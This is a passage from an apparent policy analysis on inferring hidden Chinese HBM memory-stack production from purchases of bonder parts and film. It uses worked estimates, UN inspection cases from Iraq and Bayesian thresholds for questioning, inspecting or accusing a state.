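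The companies are serious about it, though. In October 2026 Naura announced that it would buy all of Nuohe Jianwei, a Beijing company whose strengths, according to 证券日报's *混合键合设备国产化驶入快车道* (2026), are optical alignment, error correction and motion control. A maker of wafer-processing machines would lack these skills, which would also help with TC bonders. According to Hsiao's *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (2026), the motive is that export controls keep Chinese firms from making the smallest transistors, and packing chips more closely together is one of the few ways left to catch up.

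A Chinese producer might therefore skip part of the thermocompression stage. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC, a contract chipmaker under the flash maker YMTC, began an HBM packaging project around 2024 with hybrid bonding and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. If these are DRAM wafers with 500 dies each, that is 18 million dies a year, or 2.25 million 8-high stacks before losses. A monitor counting heaters and film would miss these stacks. But XMC was still developing the vertical connections through the dies at the start of 2026, and it must get the DRAM from another company.

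### What disappears with a home-built bonder

A foreign bonder leaves sales and installation records abroad even if its owner fits copied parts. When a Chinese factory buys a Chinese bonder, there are no such records outside China. The factory will probably also buy heaters and nozzles from the same local company for as long as the machine runs. The monitor loses data on orders for parts (O) and also on the number of machines (B), which it needs to calculate the ceiling on output.

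Suppose the example factory has four foreign bonders and adds four equally fast Chinese ones. Its output doubles to 2 million stacks a year, but it still orders 26 foreign heaters, or 6.5 per foreign bonder, so the heater orders don't show the increase. Only the film orders double, and only if the factory still buys foreign film.

A Chinese bonder may still contain some foreign components, such as cameras, position sensors and bearings. Orders for these could be a clue to how many machines the maker is building. But these components don't wear out with each bond, and they fit many other kinds of machine. PrecisioNext also says it developed the Loong's motion platform itself.

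Tom's Hardware expects new Chinese equipment to slow the rise in yield, especially where factories lack good inspection tools. According to TrendForce, EE Times China estimated that losing Hanmi's bonders could raise Chinese memory makers' wafer costs by nearly 30%. A private company would hesitate to accept that increase, but a government that wants its own supply of AI chips may pay for it.

### What poor copies do to the estimate

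A copied heater may not last as long as the original, so the monitor can't simply add the two together. If a copy lasts λ times as long as an original, and the stock contains only originals, the formula becomes

S = hL(O + λC − ΔI)/b

The table applies this to the factory that makes 1 million 12-high stacks a year. It assumes that originals last for Watlow's 460,000 bonds and that copies last a third as long.

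| Share of bonds on copied heaters | Foreign heaters used | Copies used | Stacks inferred from foreign heaters only (million) | Stacks inferred from all heaters, if the monitor ignores λ (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 20 | 20 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 13 | 39 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 78 | 0 | 3.0 |

A monitor who misses the copies will think output is falling, while one who finds them all but counts them as originals will think it is rising sharply. At 50%, the first monitor's estimate is half the true output and the second's is double, so finding the copies without knowing their quality can be worse than missing them.

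Poor copies can also spoil stacks. Suppose uneven heating lowers the success rate per bond from 99.8% to 97%. The share of good 12-high stacks then drops from 97.6% to 69.4%. If the factory finds the bad stacks only at the end, it needs 17.3 bonds per good stack instead of 12.3. Together with the shorter life, this raises the number of heaters per million good stacks from 27 to 113. Film per good stack rises by 41%, so a monitor who counts film perfectly but doesn't know about the rejects will overestimate output by 41%.

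A monitor could measure λ if it could get a few copies to test. *Advanced Ceramic Heaters Improve IC Packaging and System Performance* gives a packaging cycle of 7 to 15 seconds, so 150,000 cycles would take 12 to 26 days. The test should include the pressing force of a real bond. The copies might turn out to be as good as the originals, since Chinese makers have had plenty of time to study Watlow's design.

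### Signs of substitution

The most useful sign is probably a fall in foreign parts per foreign bonder. In the example, the factory goes from 6.5 foreign heaters per bonder to about 3.3 when copies take over half the work. The monitor needs to know how many foreign bonders are installed, and this is still worth counting in China. In April 2025, TrendForce reported that Chinese memory makers were ordering more TC bonders as they scaled up HBM2. Despite the rumor that it had stopped supplying China, Hanmi showed new bonders in Shanghai in March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026).

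A factory would also order fewer parts per bonder if it were using up a stockpile or running its bonders less. The sequence in which orders fall can help to separate these cases. A factory switching to local parts will probably replace collets first, then nozzles, then heaters, because collets are the easiest to make and heaters the hardest. Idle machines would reduce orders for all three parts, and for film, at about the same time. A stockpile is harder to rule out, since the factory may have stored more of one part than another, but orders should have jumped earlier.

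Purchases of raw materials are much less promising. A heater the size of Watlow's contains about 2.7 grams of aluminum nitride. Even if the factory used only copies, and nine in ten broke during manufacture, a year's supply would take about 2 kilograms of powder. A single wafer heater can weigh more than that. Resin purchases are no more promising, because the film takes so little resin. The coating line would be easier to notice, although companies also use such lines to make tapes and films for other electronics.

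Chinese companies publish some of the best clues. Naura described its new hybrid bonders in a half-year report and announced the purchase of Nuohe Jianwei in a notice to investors. Such documents can show when a machine moves from testing to sales. They seldom include the number sold or the buyer's name, and a listed company has reasons to make its progress sound good.

If inspectors can get into a factory, they can look through its worn parts. A copied heater may have no serial number, or one that doesn't fit the foreign maker's series, and an X-ray would show a different heating element inside. But short-lived copies pile up in the scrap faster than originals. If copies last a third as long and make up 75% of the scrapped heaters, they made only half of the bonds. Inspectors should also check which heaters are in the machines that day, because that share isn't biased by how quickly each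 kind wears out.

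## Deciding whether a discrepancy means hidden production

Suppose the factory in the worked example declares 1 million stacks for the year, but a monitor estimates 1.4 million from the factory's orders. At Watlow's mean heater life, the discrepancy is about ten heaters, because the factory received 36 and the monitor expected 26.

A 40% gap means very little if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3.5. It is worth pursuing if the monitor has calibrated the estimate against an inspected year on the same line, though it could still be due to chance. If heaters fail at random and the line used 26 in the inspected year, a gap this large should appear about one year in eight without any change in output, but it should almost never appear if heaters mostly wear out with age.

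### Innocent explanations

A factory could also order 40% more heaters for several reasons unrelated to hidden output. The table shows how large each change would have to be and how a monitor could test for it.

| Explanation | Change needed | Film orders | Record or inspection that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling yield in stacking | Success per bond drops from 99.8% to 97% | Rise by about 40% | Final-test logs; a count of rejected stacks |
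| A new product | A move from 12-high to 16-high stacks explains a rise of 33% | Rise by a third | Teardown of a recent stack |
| A bad batch of heaters | Heaters last 29% fewer bonds | No change | Warranty claims; serial numbers of failed heaters |
| A change of supplier | The factory moves orders for ten heaters to a supplier that the monitor watches | No change | The old supplier's sales records |
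| Other packaging work | 4.8 million extra placements, enough to mount about 530,000 AI processors with eight stacks each | No change | Bonder logs; shipments of packaged processors |

Three smaller changes that each raised heater use by 12% would together explain the gap. Ten spare heaters in storage would also explain it.

On a line that uses film, checking film orders is the easiest test. If they haven't changed, the monitor should look first for a bad batch, a new supplier or packaging work. If film orders have also risen by 40%, the most likely explanations are falling yield, taller stacks and hidden production. Cutting open one recent stack would show whether the stacks have become taller.

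Falling yield is harder to distinguish from hidden production, because both use up more wear parts and consumables of every kind. But a factory whose yield fell that far would have about 440,000 rejected stacks. Inspectors could count them and retest a sample. If the rejects are missing, or many of them work, the factory's explanation is probably false.

The count matters because a state can invent losses to hide production. Iraq told UN inspectors in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), it had destroyed only 83 and inflated the number to hide that it was making its own missile engines.

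### When the orders look normal

Suppose the factory declares 1 million stacks and orders 26 heaters, the number the monitor expects for that output. A second, secret site could be making 400,000 stacks a year with about ten heaters from a stockpile or a local workshop, and the monitor's estimate would still match the declaration.

Iraq equipped its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, in much this way. According to a United Nations (2006) summary of its inspections, Iraq built the plant in the desert in 1988 without foreign contractors. It tried to buy large fermenters (tanks for growing bacteria) abroad, but the suppliers couldn't get export licenses. Iraq then moved in fermenters from a veterinary laboratory and a protein plant that it already owned. Records of new fermenter imports would therefore have been poor evidence of the plant's capacity. Iraq also falsified paperwork to make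 one fermenter and imported spare parts seem to be for other users.

Iraq still had to import growth media for the bacteria at Al Hakam, and a secret HBM site would likewise need DRAM wafers, whatever parts it used. Making 400,000 stacks of 12 DRAM dies each, enough for 50,000 AI chips with eight stacks per chip, would take about 12,000 wafers if 90% of dies and 90% of stacks were good. Those wafers would have to go missing from a memory plant's records, and the stacks would eventually turn up in AI chips. A monitor that distrusts normal-looking orders should therefore compare the plant's wafer production with its memory sales, and the number of stacks in the state's AI chips with the number the state has declared or imported.

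### Iraq's missing growth medium

Growth medium is a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, and hospitals use it to diagnose infections. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UN inspectors that its military biological program had consisted of ten people doing basic research. In an April 1995 report to the UN Security Council, the inspectors explained why they didn't believe this.

Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. By its own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

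Other details didn't fit hospital use either. Opened medium spoils quickly, so hospitals normally buy packages of up to 1 kilogram, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq also hadn't ordered the types that hospitals use most, and had ordered types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.

The inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had ordered too much by mistake, sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals in 1989 and lost them all, along with the paperwork, in riots after the war. But it had apparently sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and it hadn't resupplied the affected hospitals from the remaining 22 tons. It had also bought more medium in large packages in 1989 and 1990, which made a single mistake implausible. Iraq produced delivery documents but later admitted that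 it had "recreated" them.

The inspectors owed much of this to a supplier they traced through the original packaging of materials found in Iraq. The supplier told them which types of medium it had sold and how much. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the inspectors tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a balance of all the equipment and medium Iraq had acquired, and became more suspicious of Al Hakam.

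Visits to the plant had not been enough. Inspectors first went there in September 1991 and noticed its air defenses, its bunkers and the weak economic case for its supposed products. But samples tested negative, and the inspectors assumed that nobody would grow dangerous bacteria in a building with such poor containment. Iraq later explained that it had accepted the risk.

On July 1, 1995, under pressure over the missing medium, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan, Iraq disclosed that it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with the agents.

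The missing medium led inspectors to the program, but they could never determine from it how much agent Iraq had made. They suspected that in July Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the 17 tons. In January 1999 they told the United Nations that they couldn't draw up a biological balance because neither side of it had a firm basis. Shortly before the 2003 war, chief inspector Hans Blix was still asking about 1,400 pounds (635 kilograms) of undeclared medium, BreakingNews.ie reported. Yet the UN's 2006 summary concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk agents in 1991. The original discrepancy was good evidence of past production, but the questions left over from it did little to show that weapons still existed.

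### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In early 2001, Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, according to a book passage reproduced by National Review. The tubes were 81 millimeters across. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The US Department of Energy, whose staff included centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely to be bodies for artillery rockets.

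The CIA and the Energy Department drew opposite conclusions from the size of Iraq's tube order. ISIS (2003) reported that the CIA inferred a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. But the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The *Case Study* published in 2005 by the WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry, says Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from them to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, but was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly developing a bomb had ever run so many, which made the order look less like a centrifuge project.

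The rocket explanation was easy to check. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 about a rocket that used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The US Army's specialists still judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, but they didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

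By then, analysts could read almost any fact as support for the centrifuge theory. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. Iraq's agent had lied, claiming that the tubes were for race cars in Lebanon. But UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, so Iraq had a reason to lie whether they were for rockets or centrifuges.

In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies agreed that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear program. UN inspectors returned to Iraq the next month. On January 8, 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave a preliminary assessment that the tubes were consistent with rockets and not directly suitable for enrichment, according to the Washington Post (2003). The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, presented that March, drew on design documents, purchase records,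 committee minutes, samples and interviews with the people involved. The agency concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

The IAEA also considered whether Iraq could do without imports. Iraq still had plenty of high-strength aluminum from the 1980s and had recently begun to make its own tubes, though probably not accurately enough for centrifuges. The agency planned to watch every capable machine with cameras around the clock and to make unannounced visits.

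After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group also concluded that the tubes were for rockets. This was correct, but it didn't explain why Iraq had demanded more precise tubes than it had previously used for the same rockets. The investigators decided that frightened engineers had tightened the specifications to avoid blame for bad rockets.

### What separated the two cases

Both items had uses other than weapons of mass destruction, so the test was whether their details fitted the innocent use better than the prohibited one. Hospitals had no use for 100-kilogram drums, while the tubes fitted a known rocket exactly and would have needed reworking for a centrifuge. Likewise, a nozzle cut to the size of a DRAM die, or film of the thickness used in HBM, is informative in a way that a generic heater isn't.

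The inspectors also had a figure for normal use, which the Army's specialists lacked for the tubes. The discrepancy in Iraq was so large that even if hospitals had used ten times as much medium as Iraq said, the 1988 shipment would still have been almost twenty years' supply. A 40% gap in heater orders is much weaker evidence, because it would disappear if the monitor had overestimated heater life by 40%.

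Access helped in both cases, but mainly when inspectors knew what to look for. They visited Al Hakam for years without finding proof. Purchase records let them ask precise questions about missing drums, and in 2003 the IAEA could ask equally precise questions about the tubes. No inspectors were in Iraq between the end of 1998 and November 2002, when US agencies were forming their judgment.

The evidence about the growth medium came from sources that could be checked against one another, including the supplier, Iraq's own statements and the drums in storage. The CIA's case was much weaker. The agency also cited purchases of magnets and machine tools, but these had innocent uses too. The reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger came from forged documents.

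### How far a discrepancy should change a monitor's belief

A likelihood ratio shows how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is hidden production, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the monitor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of hidden production, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of states with hidden production would show a heater gap of 40% or more, since the rest would use stored or local parts, and that 15% of honest states would show such a gap for innocent reasons. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so if the monitor finds a gap that large, the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability of hidden production rises to 31%, which still leaves an innocent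 explanation more likely.

This assumes a calibrated estimate. If the monitor had to guess part life, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1 for a state secretly making 50% more stacks than it declares. That would raise the probability of hidden production from 10% to 11%.

A second source can help a great deal, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Falling yield would raise orders for both film and heaters, so an honest factory with a heater gap is fairly likely to have a film gap too. The table assumes that a film gap accompanies the heater gap in 50% of honest cases and 80% of cases with hidden production, a ratio of 1.6. For an unrelated source, such as production codes on captured or purchased stacks, it assumes a mismatch with the factory's records in 5% of honest cases and 50% of cases with hidden production.

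| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of hidden production |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 10% |
| Heater gap | 4 | 31% |
| Heater gap, but normal film orders | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 15% |
| Heater gap and film gap | 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 | 42% |
| Heater gap and film gap, wrongly treated as independent | 4 × 4 = 16 | 64% |
| Heater gap and mismatched production codes | 4 × 10 = 40 | 82% |

US agencies mistook weak support for independent confirmation. The CIA became more confident about the tubes because the Army's specialists agreed with it, although those specialists hadn't compared the tubes with Iraq's rockets. The WMD Commission also found that a daily stream of reports could seem to confirm a claim even when they all came from one source.

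Normal orders are evidence against hidden production. With the same invented figures, 40% of states with hidden production would show no heater gap, compared with 85% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.47, which lowers the probability of hidden production from 10% to 5%. But if the state has a large stockpile, perhaps only 20% of hidden programs would show a gap. Normal orders would then barely lower the probability, from 10% to 9.5%.

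### When to ask, inspect or accuse

How sure a monitor needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. If F is the cost of acting against an innocent state and M the cost of failing to act against a guilty one, the monitor should act when the probability of hidden production exceeds

p = F/(F + M)

Asking a state about a discrepancy does little harm, so the monitor can accept questioning many innocent states, but a false accusation could wreck an agreement. The ratios in the table are judgments about the relative harm of each error, and a government with different priorities would choose different ones.

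| Action | Assumed F : M | Probability needed | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 : 6 | 14% | A calibrated heater gap of 40%, even if film orders are normal |
| Inspection | 1 : 2 | 33% | Matching gaps in heaters and film, or a heater gap that the state can't explain |
| Accusation | 19 : 1 | 95% | An undeclared line, undeclared stacks or original records of them |

If 15% of honest factories show a discrepancy each year, a monitor watching 20 of them will see about three false alarms a year. The monitor should be able to resolve most of these by asking the factory for an explanation.

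The monitor should ask for yield logs, scrap counts and heater replacement records before it reveals the size of the gap. According to the United Nations, Iraq didn't know exactly what the inspectors had learned from its suppliers, so it often named suppliers they had never heard of. Once it knew they were looking for 17 tons of growth medium, it could try to make its figures fit. The monitor should also ask for original records, since a factory can write a plausible yield log afterwards.

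If the answers don't explain the gap, inspectors should go where the records disagree most. In December 1994 the UN began a series of intensive inspections in Iraq, with audits at ten sites chosen because their records disagreed most. The work took too many people and too much money to be done everywhere. At an HBM factory, inspectors would compare the bonders' logs with the worn heaters and retest the rejected stacks. They should write down beforehand what would count as an innocent explanation, so that they can't later dismiss one as a cover story.

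An accusation needs much more than a discrepancy in orders. A heater gap alone supports a 31% probability of hidden production, and the monitor would need further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 43 to reach 95%. In April 1995, with 17 tons of growth medium missing, the inspectors reported only that Iraq's accounting was "not acceptable" and that they couldn't be confident it had made no biological weapons. A monitor with ten unexplained heaters and no access to the factory could make a similar report and ask for an inspection. If the state refused, the monitor should become more suspicious, but the refusal wouldn't justify an accusation either, because honest companies also have trade secrets to protect.
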